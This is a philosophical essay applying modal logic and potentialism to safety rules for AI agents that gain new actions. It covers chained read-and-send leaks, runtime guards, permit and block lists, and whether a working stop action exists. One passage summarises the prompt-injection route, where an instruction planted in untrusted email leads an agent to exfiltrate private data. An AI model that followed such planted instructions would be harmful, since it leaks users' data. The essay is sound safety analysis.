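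Logics of action have a similar predicate. In the logic of *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025), Poss(a) means that it is possible to execute a. For example, a robot can drop an object only while holding it. That logic also has a box, but its box means "after any sequence of actions", and the names of the actions are fixed from the start. The box in □∀a Safe(a) instead concerns how the agent develops.

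With availability added, there are at least four ways to write the designer's rule:

- ∀a Safe(a): every action that exists now is safe now.
- ∀a □Safe(a): every action that exists now is safe and will stay safe.
- □∀a Safe(a): at every accessible stage, every action that exists there is safe.
- □∀a (Available(a) → Safe(a)): at every accessible stage, every action that the agent can execute is safe.

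We can compare them using three versions of the agent with the actions r (read the file), w (write in the log) and s (send what is in working memory). The unprotected version is the original one. In the filtered version, a program inspects each action before it starts and blocks any that contains an r before an s. In the guarded version, every action can start, but the sending tool does nothing if an r has already run in the same action.

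| Formula | Unprotected, stage 0 | Unprotected, stage 1 | Filtered, stage 0 | Filtered, stage 1 | Guarded, every stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∀a Safe(a) | true | false | true | false | true |
| ∀a □Safe(a) | true | false | true | false | true |
| □∀a Safe(a) | false | false | false | false | true |
| □∀a (Available(a) → Safe(a)) | false | false | true | true | true |

The filter makes only the last formula true. The chained action rs still exists from stage 1 on and would leak if it ran, but the agent cannot run it. The guard changes rs so that it reads the file and sends nothing.

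The first two formulas have the same truth values throughout, because in this example an action never changes from safe to unsafe. They would differ if a possible update made s attach the private file to every message. Then s would be safe at stage 0 but not permanently.

### Why the order of box and quantifier matters

The second and third formulas differ only in the order of □ and ∀. Logicians have names for the two inferences between them:

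- Converse Barcan formula: □∀x φ(x) → ∀x □φ(x)
- Barcan formula: ∀x □φ(x) → □∀x φ(x)

Hamkins and Linnebo note that the converse Barcan formula holds in every system of stages that meets their conditions. To see why, suppose □∀a Safe(a) is true at a stage S. Let b be any action at S, and let T be any stage accessible from S. Domains only grow, so b still exists at T, and b is safe there because every action at T is safe. Therefore b is safe at every stage accessible from S. Since b was arbitrary, ∀a □Safe(a) is true at S.

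The modal rule □∀a Safe(a) therefore already protects against existing actions becoming dangerous. Adding a second box, as in □∀a □Safe(a), to require that every future action also stay safe after it appears would not strengthen the rule, because any stage accessible from a later stage is also accessible from the present one.

The Barcan formula fails for the unprotected agent. At stage 0, r, w and s are each permanently safe, so ∀a □Safe(a) is true. But rs exists at stage 1 and leaks, so □∀a Safe(a) is false. A designer could therefore prove that none of the three original actions will ever leak, but the proof would not protect against the first chain.

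*The Possibilism-Actualism Debate* gives a similar example about people. Pope Francis had no children but could have had some, yet it does not seem to follow that someone who actually exists could have been his child. Likewise, ◇∃a ¬Safe(a) is true at stage 0, because a leaking action could come to exist, but ∃a ◇¬Safe(a) is false, because no action that exists at that stage could come to leak. The entry also explains that both Barcan formulas hold in the simplest modal logic, in which all possible worlds share one domain. Anyone who models an agent with a fixed set of actions makes the same assumption, and so cannot express the difference between checking that present actions will always be safe and checking that all future actions will be safe.

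*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a closely related result about capabilities. In its model, a composition rule gives an agent a new capability once the agent has all the capabilities the rule requires. A set of capabilities is safe if no forbidden capability can be reached from it by applying these rules. The union of two safe sets can be unsafe. In the smallest example, a single rule gives an agent the forbidden capability f once it has both u₁ and u₂, so {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe but {u₁, u₂} is not.

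The running example fits this pattern. An agent with only r and w can never leak, however long its chains are, and neither can an agent with only s and w, but an agent that combines their actions can. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a practical version, in which an attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The attacker's instructions come from the untrusted content. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an attacker can plant such an instruction in an email, and that an agent that reads it may then make tool calls that look normal individually but do harm together.

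Spera acknowledges that the mathematical point is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Spera also reports that 42.6% of the multi-tool runs examined, from two public benchmarks, contained a step that required several capabilities at once. Such joint dependencies are therefore common in agents' work, but most of them need not be dangerous.

If someone adds a composition rule, Spera's method recomputes everything reachable from the agent's capabilities and checks again for forbidden capabilities. This comes close to evaluating □∀ over all the stages that known rules can produce. But the modeller lists a finite set of capabilities in advance, and the calculation leaves out any capability not on the list.

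### A guard that survives chaining

With the guarded agent, □∀a Safe(a) is true at stage 0, even though chaining will produce actions that nobody has examined. An action can leak only if an s sends something after an r in the same action, and the guard prevents this in a chain of any length, so the designer does not need to know which chains the agent will build.

The guard resembles an example policy in Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which studies mechanisms that watch a program run and stop it just before it breaks a rule. The policy prohibits sending a message after reading a file. Its monitor has two states. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and from then on rejects every attempt to send.

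Schneider's monitor never returns to its first state, but the guard in the example can reset after each action because that is when the agent's working memory empties. Without the reset, the guard would also prevent the agent from reading the file in one action and sending a harmless message in the next.

More recent systems apply rules of this kind to language-model agents. *LEANGUARD* (2026) expresses rules about tool calls in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. For example, a rule can require the agent to read a resource before writing to it. Lean checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, so the system does not need a new proof for each call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a rule language with the predicates Before, After, Forall and Exists.

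The "before" and "after" in such rules refer to the steps of a run. They can express the guard on s, but they do not by themselves determine what happens when the agent's tools change. Suppose the agent acquires a second sending action, p, which publishes the contents of working memory on a website. If the guard is part of s, rp leaks, but if the guard checks all data where it leaves the machine, whichever tool sent it, rp is harmless. The modal rule therefore favours guards that respond to what an action does over guards that respond to its name.

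### A way to stop that does not exist yet

So far, the potentialist translation has given the rule that the designer wanted. It gives a bad result for a different kind of requirement, "in every state there is a way to stop". Write this as ∀s ∃a Stops(a, s), where s now stands for a state of the world and not for the sending action. The translation is

□∀s ◇∃a Stops(a, s)

This means that for any state that could come to exist, an action that stops the agent in that state could also come to exist. For example, a hypothetical backup agent has a halt action at stage 0 that works while it is planning a backup but not while it is copying files. At stage 0 or any later stage, its developers could install an update that adds a way to interrupt copying. The translated requirement is therefore true at stage 0, although an operator who sees the agent copying over the wrong disk cannot stop it. The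 requirement would stay true even if the developers never installed the update, because ◇ requires only that they could.

What the operator needs is a stop action that already exists, at the present stage and at every later one:

□∀s ∃a Stops(a, s)

This is false at stage 0 and becomes true with the update, provided that any states added later also have a stop action. The requirement covers every state that may arise, but a stop action is useful only if it exists when that state does, so the quantifiers over states and actions need different treatment. Numbers do not raise this problem, since the next number can come later without harm.

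The corrected formula has the form of Gödel's translation, which Linnebo and Shapiro rejected for numbers because it would require infinitely many numbers at one stage. Applied to stopping, the formula does not require infinitely many actions at one stage, because a single stop action can work in every state.

However, the mirroring theorem does not apply to the corrected formula, □∀s ∃a Stops(a, s), because it covers only formulas in which every quantifier has its modal operator, and ∃a has none. No translated formula can replace it either. Under the theorem's conditions, a translated formula without free variables has the same truth value at every accessible stage, but the corrected formula is false before the update and true after it.

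Ordinary reasoning can go wrong if "all actions" means □∀ while "some action" means plain ∃. We normally infer "some action stops the agent" from "not all actions fail to stop the agent". During copying at stage 0, the premise is true because the update could add an action that stops the agent, but the conclusion is false because no such action exists yet.

Availability matters for options as well, but it enters the formula differently. A prohibition has the form "if the agent can execute a, then a is safe". A guaranteed option has to say that the agent can execute a and that a stops it:

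□∀s ∃a (Available(a, s) ∧ Stops(a, s))

If we wrote → instead of ∧, any unavailable action would satisfy the requirement. For example, a halt action the operator had disabled would count as a way to stop.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the kind of definition an option needs. The set of actions open to the agent depends on its history. Each intended action has a safe default, which is the action in the same set that serves the same intent while committing the agent to the least in the outside world. The default must come from the current set, so a future action does not qualify. The definition cannot ensure that the set contains a good default, so the agent's designers have to provide one.

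The contrast between prohibitions and options also appears in Schneider's work on monitoring. A monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation shows up after finitely many steps. "No user is forever denied access" fails this test because access may still come after any wait. Adding a maximum waiting time makes the rule pass. The promise that a stop action could come to exist also has no deadline, so the action's absence at any given stage does not refute it. A limit of one or two stages may be reasonable for some requirements, such as a repair for a newly found fault, but an emergency stop has to exist at once.

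*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* includes another requirement of this type, that "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". In a simple version, the agent loses a point whenever it enters a state from which it cannot return. Whether it can return, possibly over several steps, depends on the transition probabilities for its existing actions. For an agent that develops, this kind of possibility must be distinguished from ◇, which also counts actions the agent lacks.

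Adding actions can break a prohibition, but removing them cannot. Spera proves the corresponding fact for capabilities, that every subset of a safe set is safe. Removing an action can, however, eliminate a guaranteed option, such as the option to stop, if that action was the only way to exercise it. Adding an action leaves existing ways to stop in place unless it interferes with them. A designer who withdraws tools to make an agent safer therefore has to check the guaranteed options again.

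### Which stages count as accessible

These formulas have no definite content until someone decides which stages are accessible. Counting more stages as accessible makes □ harder to satisfy and ◇ easier. It therefore strengthens both a prohibition such as □∀a Safe(a) and a guaranteed option such as □∀s ∃a Stops(a, s). Its effect on □∀s ◇∃a Stops(a, s) is mixed, because there are more states to cover but also more stages at which a stop action might exist.

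For example, suppose the guard is part of s. If the accessible stages are those that chaining can produce, □∀a Safe(a) is true. If they also include stages at which the agent has installed the unguarded action p, the formula is false. The agent and the wording of the rule are the same in both cases.

One natural choice is to treat a stage as accessible if the designers permit it. This suits a company that controls updates and can specify which tools the agent may install. But what counts as permitted must not depend on the rule. If "permitted" means "contains no leaking actions", then □∀a Safe(a) is true of every agent. A stage that the agent can reach by a series of permitted steps is also accessible, even if nobody would have approved the result. For instance, permission to install tools from public repositories may make more stages accessible than the designers expect. *Your Agent May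 Misevolve* reports that the agents it tested consistently struggled to detect security problems hidden deep in such repositories.

Another choice is to count only likely stages, which keeps far-fetched developments from dominating the rule. But this does not fit the logic, in which any stage accessible from an accessible stage is itself accessible. Suppose each step of development has a 90% chance of happening once the previous one has, and a stage counts as accessible if its chance is at least 50%. A stage six steps away has a chance of 0.9⁶, or about 53%, and counts. The next stage has a chance of about 48% from the starting point and does not count, even though it is accessible from the sixth.

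If only stages within six steps count as accessible and the first leaking action appears at the seventh step, □∀a Safe(a) is true at the start but false one step later, although nothing unexpected has happened. Accessibility is not transitive under this limit, so □p → □□p fails and Hamkins and Linnebo's conditions do not hold. Likelihood is also a poor guide to which stages to include when an attacker is trying to bring about an unlikely one. It seems better to choose a set of stages that is closed under further development, and then estimate separately how likely the agent is to leave it.

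The widest choice counts every stage that is physically possible, and it protects best against wrong guesses about how the agent will develop. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* makes a similar case for telling an agent to avoid both unsafe states and states from which it could quickly reach one. If a simulation underestimates some risks, an agent trained in it with the stricter instruction may still behave well in the real world.

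### Does the widest choice forbid almost everything?

One objection is that a rule over all physically possible stages would leave a capable agent with nothing it may do. Schneider describes this danger for policies in general. A policy stricter than the intended one still prevents every violation, but it may also rule out harmless behaviour, or in the extreme case all behaviour. An agent with no available actions trivially satisfies □∀a (Available(a) → Safe(a)).

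The number of forbidden actions is a poor measure of this danger. In the example, the filter blocks 41 of 120 actions at stage 2 and 7,537 of 9,840 at stage 3. As the chains get longer, the share it allows falls towards zero. But every action it blocks would leak, so the agent loses no harmless actions.

The number of harmless actions that a rule forbids is a better measure. Suppose the designer has neither a filter nor a guard and makes □∀a Safe(a) true by removing r. Stage 2 then has only the 30 strings of up to four letters made from w and s. The agent loses the 41 leaking actions, but also 49 harmless ones. Removing s instead would eliminate just as many harmless actions. So a rule about all future actions can rule out many harmless actions or few, depending on how the designer enforces it.

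The objection does succeed, in a different form, against the widest choice of reachable stages. It is physically possible for someone to switch off the filter or replace the guarded sending tool. If those stages count, even □∀a (Available(a) → Safe(a)) is false for all three versions of the agent. The rule then does not distinguish a carefully guarded agent from an unprotected one, and a designer who applied it strictly could deploy neither.

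One way out is to replace Available(a) with "the agent runs a", so that the rule covers what the agent does rather than what it can do. An agent could then comply even at a stage without a filter, by never running a leaking action. This version forbids only the leaks, but it relies on the agent's behaviour instead of a barrier.

The other solution is to count only the stages at which the guard remains in place, and to argue separately that development will stay within those stages. That argument has to cover new tools as well as tampering. *LEANGUARD* suggests a useful default, which is that a check fails if the data its rule needs are missing or malformed. A guard that treated new tools the same way would block p until someone had established whether p sends data out of the machine. This would also delay harmless new tools, but the agent could keep both r and s.

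## Two readings without modality: one fixed totality, or one stage at a time

The modal rule depends on a difficult choice of accessible stages, so a designer may ask whether ordinary quantifiers would be enough. One option is to quantify over a fixed domain large enough to include every action the agent could ever have. The other is to quantify over only the actions that exist now, and to repeat the evaluation whenever new ones appear.

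### Everything the agent could ever output

An agent affects the world through some channel, such as typed commands, network messages or signals to a motor. If the channel accepts only finitely many symbols, every action is a finite string of those symbols, including actions that nobody has thought of. The designer can then quantify over all the strings at once. In the running example, the symbols are r (read the private file), w (write in the log) and s (send what is in working memory). If A* is the set of all finite strings of these letters, the fixed-domain rule is

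∀a ∈ A*: Safe(a)

This is false for the unprotected agent, because A* contains rs, but true for the guarded agent, because its s sends nothing when it follows an r in the same action. The modal rule gave the same results at stage 0, but the fixed-domain rule contains no reference to stages.

A* is infinite, but only a potentialist of Aristotle's kind would reject it for that reason. In practice, the domain may be finite. If an action is a string of 1,000 symbols with 256 possible values each, there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ actions. Nobody could check them one by one, but an argument like the one for the guard could cover them all.

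Some writers on AI take a domain of this kind for granted. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami 2025) proposes that regulators limit how many steps an agent may take on its own. The possible states of a complex environment are hard to define or observe, whereas the action space is "well-defined at development". Osogami assumes that developers can find and exclude harmful individual actions, and that the danger comes from sequences of thousands or millions of steps. In the simplest version of the proposal, if all sequences of up to T − 1 steps are known to have very low risk, sequences of T steps count as low-risk, and the agent may take T steps unsupervised.

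With the invented agent, no single letter causes a leak, but rs does. We can therefore infer little about the next length from a perfect record at one length unless we also know how the actions interact. Osogami allows for some increase in risk, from "very low" to "low", but the owner of the file may not be able to accept even one leak.

*Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) deals with agents that gain actions, but still uses a fixed totality. It represents every possible action, present or future, as a point in a vector space. For example, the point for a tutorial video might encode its topic, difficulty and length. The agent starts with no actions, receives new ones in batches and never loses any. It does not know the underlying space and sees only a list of separate actions.

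Chandak and colleagues concede that if new actions could be completely arbitrary, there would be "very little hope" of learning about them from past experience. They therefore assume that nearby actions have similar effects:

‖P(s′ | s, e₁) − P(s′ | s, e₂)‖₁ ≤ ρ ‖e₁ − e₂‖₁

Here e₁ and e₂ are the points for two actions, s and s′ are states of the world, and ρ is a constant. The left side adds up the differences between the two actions' chances of leading to each next state. Suppose ρ is 2 and a new action is 0.05 away from one that people have tested. The differences then add up to at most 0.1, so the chance of any kind of outcome differs by at most half of that, or 0.05. If the tested action has a 1% chance of causing harm, the new one has at most a 6% chance.

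This lets the fixed-domain reading support a conclusion about an action before anyone has tried it, which is a real advantage. But the assumption is demanding. In the unprotected agent, rw never leaks and rs always does, so with ρ = 2 their points must be at least 1 apart, although the strings differ by only one letter. A designer would have to know a good deal about leaks to arrange the space correctly. The space must also contain every action that *might* become available, so choosing it still requires a view about what is possible.

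### Does a growing domain presuppose a finished one?

Cantor had a general argument that we need a fixed totality. Harding (2025), in *Paradoxes of Infinity and Beyond*, examines it under the historian Michael Hallett's name for it, "the domain principle". Cantor accepted that mathematics needs variable quantities, but he argued that to study one, we must know beforehand which values it can take. If the collection of those values could also vary, the study would have no fixed basis. The values must therefore form a definite collection, and if there are infinitely many, the collection is actually infinite.

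The designer's original rule, "No action leaks", seems to confirm Cantor's worry. It was true at stage 0 and became false at stage 1 only because its domain had changed.

The philosopher Graham Priest defends the principle with an example from algebra. The claim that every quadratic equation has a root is true if complex numbers count as roots and false if only real numbers do, so it has no determinate meaning until we choose a domain. Harding replies that this is an uncertainty about which of two domains we mean. It can arise for finite domains too, and we can usually remove it by adding a suitable predicate. The example therefore shows that we must say what we are talking about, which is less than Cantor wanted. Richard Cartwright rejects the principle altogether. He argues that objects can exist without a set, or anything like a set, that contains them all. Otherwise nobody could quantify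 over all sets, since there is no set of all sets.

The agent's designer therefore has to settle what counts as an action but does not have to collect the actions first. The modal rule also provides the fixed support that Cantor required. If any two developments can later be brought together and the safety of an action never changes, □∀a Safe(a) has the same truth value at every stage, even though the domain grows.

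Hamkins asks why it matters that the potential objects of a convergent system do not exist yet, if the way they will come to exist is already determined. Hamkins therefore calls convergent potentialism implicitly actualist, and contrasts it with "radical branching", in which some statements could become true but might not, depending on how things develop. An agent that can only chain r, w and s is a convergent case with A* as its limit, so on Hamkins's argument, its designer might as well drop the box and quantify over A*.

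Linnebo and Shapiro raise the same worry about their own view, that it may be "actualism in potentialist garb". They first answer that the two theories mean different things, but they admit that this answer is convincing only to the extent that we understand the modality. This dependence weakens the answer for sets, but much less for actions, where the difference between a possible action and an actual one may be just whether somebody has installed a program.

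Their second answer is that the theories disagree about plural comprehension. Applied to the agent, the disputed claim is

◇∃xx □∀a (a ≺ xx ↔ a leaks)

This means that at some stage there could be some actions that include every leaking action there will ever be. It is false for the unprotected agent, because each stage contains only finitely many strings and later stages add longer ones that leak. Even if, as an actualist replies, the leaking strings in A* are all there already, nobody can write infinitely many strings in a file one after another. So the Aristotelian is right about stored lists, whatever the truth about infinity. The designer can, however, store the condition "contains an r before an s", which applies to strings of any length. The second answer therefore gives a reason to prefer conditions to lists, but it does not show that we need the box.

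The example of the agent that makes backups is a more direct reply to Hamkins. The agent had no way to stop while copying files at stage 0, but its developers could add one. If they are bound to add it eventually, the limit contains the stop action, and "in every state there is a way to stop" is true there. But that doesn't help an operator who needs to stop the agent today. When an action comes to exist often matters for safety, and the limit doesn't record this. An actualist can add this information by writing "a exists at stage t" and quantifying over stages as well as actions. But that is how logicians normally define the box, so the two sides then differ mainly in notation.

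### New channels and new effects

The argument from the output channel depends on the agent always having the same channel. Suppose the guard is part of s and someone installs the publishing tool p. The string rp leaks but is not in A*, so "every action in A* is safe" is still true but no longer covers everything the agent can do.

The designer could respond by choosing a more basic channel. Suppose the agent does everything by typing characters into a command line. The domain is then all finite strings of characters, and installing p does not enlarge it, because the agent could always have typed the letter p. Before the installation, the machine would have returned an error message, and now it publishes the contents of memory.

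The domain has stopped growing, but the safety of its members is no longer fixed. "Every string is safe to type" can be true one day and false the next. To rule this out, the designer has to require that every string be safe and stay safe:

∀a □Safe(a)

With a domain that never grows, this formula is equivalent to □∀a Safe(a), so it reintroduces the box, and the designer still faces the same question of which later stages count. Chandak and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that only the set of available actions changes and the rest of the decision problem stays fixed. That assumption is reasonable for a system that recommends videos, but much less so for an agent that can install software.

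A defender of the fixed domain can include the installed software in the state. The rule then covers every pair of a state and a string, and the effect of a string in a given state never changes. This works well for a closed machine whose possible memory contents form a known set. For an agent on the internet, the state would also have to include the websites and people the agent interacts with. Osogami turned to actions because such states are hard to define.

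Raw output also leaves out information that a safety rule needs. Suppose the private file contains the number 4071, and the agent sends the message "4071". This is a leak if the agent copied the number from the file, but the same message is harmless if the number is a customer's order number. The letters of the running example are not quite enough either, because an r followed by an s is a leak only if both belong to the same action. A record of the letters therefore needs another symbol to mark where each action ends.

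This one is easy to repair, but a more general tension remains. Descriptions such as "read the private file" and "send" can be used to define harm, but a list of them goes out of date when someone adds a tool. A list of characters or electrical signals is much less likely to go out of date, but a rule about them must also refer to the surrounding system to distinguish a leak from an order number. The fixed-domain reading works best where one level of description can both define harm and stay up to date, for instance in a game or on a machine whose software nobody can change.

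### A rule for the actions there are now

The stage-by-stage reading does without a final domain. It resembles generality relativism, the view that no use of "everything" covers absolutely everything. Studd (2019), in *Everything, more or less*, defends a version on which a more inclusive "everything" is always available. The opposing view, absolutism, is that we sometimes talk about absolutely everything.

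Relativists disagree about what limits the range of "everything". In an example from Studd (2011), *Absolute and Relative Generality*, someone looks at the bottles and glasses on a table and says that everything is empty. A second speaker takes a new bottle out of the fridge and replies that not everything is. They do not really disagree, because each is talking about a different range of things. Restrictionists think that some such limit is always in force. Expansionists, including Studd, think that a speaker can quantify over everything the language covers, but that we can always reinterpret the language to cover more. An agent can have limits of both kinds. An operator restricts its options by hiding some tools from it, and the agent expands them by acquiring p.

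The main argument for relativism again comes from Russell's paradox. Santos (2010) states it in the notation of Kit Fine's *Relatively Unrestricted Quantification*. For any interpretation I of the quantifier, reasoning like Russell's gives an interpretation J that ranges over something I leaves out:

∀I ∃J ¬(J ⊆ I)

There is no absolutely unrestricted interpretation, because it would have to contain every other one. *Book Review* (2021), a review in *Mind* of Studd's 2019 book, explains that Fine and Studd differ over how the range expands. Fine holds that the ontology under consideration changes without anyone creating new sets, while Studd holds that the meaning of the quantifier changes. This dispute hardly matters for agents, because their programs do come into existence.

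If no quantifier covers everything, we need another account of general principles. Charles Parsons suggested in the 1970s that statements about all sets are systematically ambiguous, so that they hold on each of indefinitely many ranges. Studd uses schemas, which are templates for sentences that logicians already rely on. For example, the law of contraposition, (¬φ → ¬ψ) → (ψ → φ), gives a different axiom for each choice of φ and ψ. Following Timothy Williamson, Studd holds that to accept a schema is to be disposed to accept each of its instances as it comes up.

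The designer's rule can have this form too. "No actionᵢ leaks" becomes a sentence when we replace i with the name of a stage. It makes sense for the designer to commit to checking each instance, and to preventing the new actions from running if the instance is false. The designer should not simply be disposed to *believe* each instance, since the one for stage 1 is false of the unprotected agent.

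This is practical because the inspector works with a finite list of actions that actually exist and does not have to guess which tools people will invent. Studd (2017) describes the dispute between absolutists and relativists as largely a trade-off between generality and "collectability". The inspector has chosen collectability, which gives a collection that someone can examine, even if it leaves something out.

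### Can the relativist state the view?

Williamson objects that relativists cannot state their position coherently. Suppose a relativist says, "In no context do we quantify over everything." If the claim does not apply to the context in which the relativist is speaking, it is too weak, because that context might cover absolutely everything. If it does apply, it implies that something lies outside that context's range. But "something" ranges only over what is inside that range, so the claim contradicts itself.

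Studd accepts that no single ordinary sentence can state relativism, but denies that this makes it false. If a version of English had no name for Bertrand Russell, its speakers could not say by name whom they were unable to name, but we could say it in our version. Similarly, a relativist can describe the limits of one domain from a wider one, and the limits of that domain from one wider still. Relativism then consists of many statements, collected in a schema.

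The stage-by-stage reading of a safety rule faces a similar difficulty. It requires someone to check the rule again *whenever* the agent gains actions, and "whenever" covers stages that have not arrived. A designer who chose this reading to avoid talking about all future actions therefore has to talk about all future checks. The designer can reply that the commitment is a mechanism and not a statement, just as Studd treats acceptance of a schema as a disposition. A program that intercepts every new tool does not have to describe the tools in advance. That reply is fair as long as nobody has to justify the mechanism. But to convince a regulator that the mechanism will protect the file, the designer has to claim that it will remain in place at every later stage, and that claim again contains the modal operator □.

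Schemas also cannot express every disagreement because, as *Book Review* points out, they are hard to negate. In the running example, suppose an auditor foresees at stage 0 that chaining will produce a leak, and so wants to reject the general claim "no actionᵢ leaks". Putting "not" in front of the template gives "not: no actionᵢ leaks", which commits the auditor to a leaking action at every stage, including stage 0, where there is none. The auditor actually means ¬□∀a Safe(a), which says that a leaking action could come to exist.

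In the 2019 book, Studd solves this by adding the interpretational modal operators. These combine with "not" and "if" in the usual way and let the relativist state relativism as a single thesis. A designer can run checks without them, but probably needs them to discuss whether the checks will be enough.

The stage-by-stage and modal readings also differ in when they reveal the problem. Discovering it at stage 1 does little harm if the agent's owner can add a filter then. But suppose the designer is about to put copies of the agent on machines that will never receive an update. On the day of release, the rule is true on the stage-by-stage reading and gives no reason for delay, but it is already false on the modal reading, while the designer can still act.

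### Checking again, and permitting only what has passed

Rechecking quickly becomes a lot of work if someone examines each action individually. In the running example, stage 4, with strings of up to 16 letters, adds more than 64 million actions. The inspector needs a test that applies to any string, such as looking for an r before an s. The check must also happen before a new action runs, because an agent that writes its own programs can reach a new stage mid-task without anyone noticing.

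A permit list deals with the timing by blocking every action that nobody has approved. It needs only a finite list, but it can make a modal rule true. Suppose that a gate allows only listed actions, that every listed action is safe and stays safe, and that the gate remains in place at all accessible stages. Let a be an action that the agent can execute at some accessible stage. The gate allows a, so a is on the list and therefore safe. Since a could be any such action, we have shown that

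□∀a (Available(a) → Safe(a))

The argument uses no information about what future actions are like, which is a strong point in favour of permit lists. But it depends on what the gate examines. If the gate approves r and s separately, without detecting that they belong to one chain, rs gets through.

A block list has the opposite default and stops only the actions on it. Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Agent Cohorts for Safe Open-Ended Exploration with Runtime Constraint Memory*, describes a system that builds such a list from its own failures. One agent, the "Disrupter", proposes unconventional actions, and a "Validator" checks each tool call before it runs. The system compiles each failure into a signed rule called a "Scar", which later generations of agents inherit. Liu proves that every unsafe action blocked in one generation is also blocked in the next, provided that nobody revokes a rule.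 This holds because each generation keeps all the old rules and an additional rule can only block more.

In modal terms, the result is

∀a (Blocked(a) → □Blocked(a))

Once the system blocks an action, it goes on blocking it. To cover newly conceived actions, the designer would need a different result:

□∀a (¬Safe(a) → Blocked(a))

The first does not imply the second, because a set can grow forever and still leave things out. For instance, a list could gain rs, rrs, rrrs and so on without ever including rws, which reads the file, writes in the log and then sends.

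The running example illustrates how much a list can miss. Suppose the designer sees rs leak at stage 1 and then either blocks that exact string, blocks every string in which an s comes directly after an r, or permits only the 11 harmless actions that exist at stage 1. The designer does not change the rule afterward.

| Stage | Leaking actions | Missed by blocking the string rs | Missed by blocking s directly after r | Missed by the permit list | Harmless actions the permit list stops |
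|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 41 | 40 | 8 | 0 | 68 |
| 3 | 7,537 | 7,536 | 1,876 | 0 | 2,292 |

The broader block rule does much better than the exact one, but it misses every leak in which only writing in the log comes between reading and sending. The permit list stops every leak, but it also stops a growing number of harmless actions. Only a rule against any r before an s stops every leak and no harmless actions, and writing that rule requires understanding why rs leaks.

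Liu relies on the Validator for safety, and the inherited list mainly saves effort. In 20 simulated runs per configuration, the full system executed no unsafe actions. It also executed none without the inherited rules, but each success then used about 15% more tokens, the units of text that language models process. Without the Validator, it executed an average of 28.6 unsafe actions per run. The system also compiled no Scars in these last runs, so they do not show how well a block list would have worked alone.

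Liu notes that the Validator needs a complete specification of the sandbox and its tools, and that an incomplete one exposes the system to "unmapped operations". The tool p would be one of these until somebody described it.

Block lists can also stop too much. In Liu's experiments, a rule against deleting databases accidentally prevented agents from reading them too. The system therefore lets people revoke rules. Removing a high-impact rule requires a person's approval, but the system removes a low-risk one if 100 sandbox trials cause no harm. Those trials test the action only with the tools the agent has at the time, so the rule may be needed again if the agent later acquires a tool that changes what the action does.

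## Whether present means of making actions settle which actions can come

The publishing tool p fell outside the set of strings A* because nobody could have built it by chaining r, w and s. The modal rule has a similar weakness. It covers every action at every accessible stage, but "accessible" could mean reachable with the tools and operations the agent has today or reachable by any route, including through tools nobody has invented yet, and a single box cannot express both meanings.

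In mathematics, Linnebo separates these two senses by giving each its own modality. The distinction is part of strict potentialism, the view that truths as well as objects come about in stages.

### Generation and determination

According to strict potentialism, every truth holds because of facts available at some stage, without help from objects that appear only later. For example, the stage at which some things form a set settles which things are its members and that nothing generated later will be one. The law that sets with the same members are identical is settled from the start, because it is part of what we mean by a set.

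Linnebo uses one pair of operators for making objects and another for settling truths:

- **Generation.** ◇ᴳφ means that the operations and materials now at hand are enough to bring about φ, and □ᴳφ means that φ holds however far we take them. Given the number 7 and the operation "next number", we can generate 8.
- **Determination.** □ᴰφ means that φ is settled now, whatever means of generation may arise later. ◇ᴰφ means that nothing settled so far rules φ out.

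Both modalities obey the axioms of S4, but Linnebo assumes convergence only for generation, since a free choice can settle a question in either of two incompatible ways. Two further principles connect the modalities. The first is called Subsumption:

□ᴰφ → □ᴳφ

If the facts at this stage already make φ true, making more objects out of the same materials cannot make it false. Every stage that present means can reach is one that the settled facts allow, so if φ is true at every stage the settled facts allow, it is true at every stage present means can reach. For example, we can never generate two different sets with the same elements, because a settled law excludes them.

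The second principle says that certain abilities are never lost:

◇ᴳ□ᴰφ → □ᴰ◇ᴳφ

If we could now make φ a settled truth, then it is settled that we will remain able to bring φ about. The principle needs the □ᴰ in its first half because growth can rule out something that was possible but never settled, such as "there are exactly two objects".

Inability, however, may be temporary, since a new means may produce what present means cannot. As the stages advance, the collection of statements that we could settle by generating more objects can only grow, and the collection of statements that might still turn out to be settled truths can only shrink. The first collection always lies inside the second. Statements in the second but not the first are open. Present means cannot settle them, but nothing rules out their becoming settled.

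### Numbers and sets of numbers

Reverse Subsumption is the principle that would close this gap:

□ᴳφ → □ᴰφ

One principle is that whatever holds of everything we can now generate is settled for good. We could justify this only if it were settled that no new means of generation will ever arise. Linnebo rejects the principle in general but accepts restricted versions for certain kinds of object.

The natural numbers are the main example. We generate them by repeatedly taking the next number, and it is plausibly settled that any number we could get can be reached this way. A new notation may name an enormous number in a few symbols, but adding 1 enough times would reach the same number. So if something is settled for each number we can generate this way, it is settled for all numbers.

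Sets of numbers are different, because any list of definitions leaves some of them out. Suppose our present means are a list of definitions, D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on, each of which picks out a set of numbers. We can define a new set that contains a number n exactly when the set defined by Dₙ does not. If D₀ defines the even numbers, D₁ the primes and D₂ the numbers above 5, the new set leaves out 0, which is even, and includes 1, which is not prime, and 2, which is not above 5. The new set differs from the set defined by each Dₙ in whether it contains n, so no definition on the list picks it out. If we add the new definition to the list, we can repeat the construction. In Linnebo's terms, any ways of generating sets of numbers allow us to specify further ways.

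Linnebo uses an idea of the mathematician Hermann Weyl to describe the contrast. A kind of object is extensionally definite if the instances we can now generate are determinately all there will be. A kind F is therefore definite when, for every condition θ,

□ᴳ(∀x: F(x)) □ᴰθ(x) → □ᴰ(∀x: F(x)) θ(x)

The notation (∀x: F(x)) means "for every x that is F". The formula means that if each F we can generate is settled to be θ, then it is settled that every F is θ. This is Reverse Subsumption restricted to one kind.

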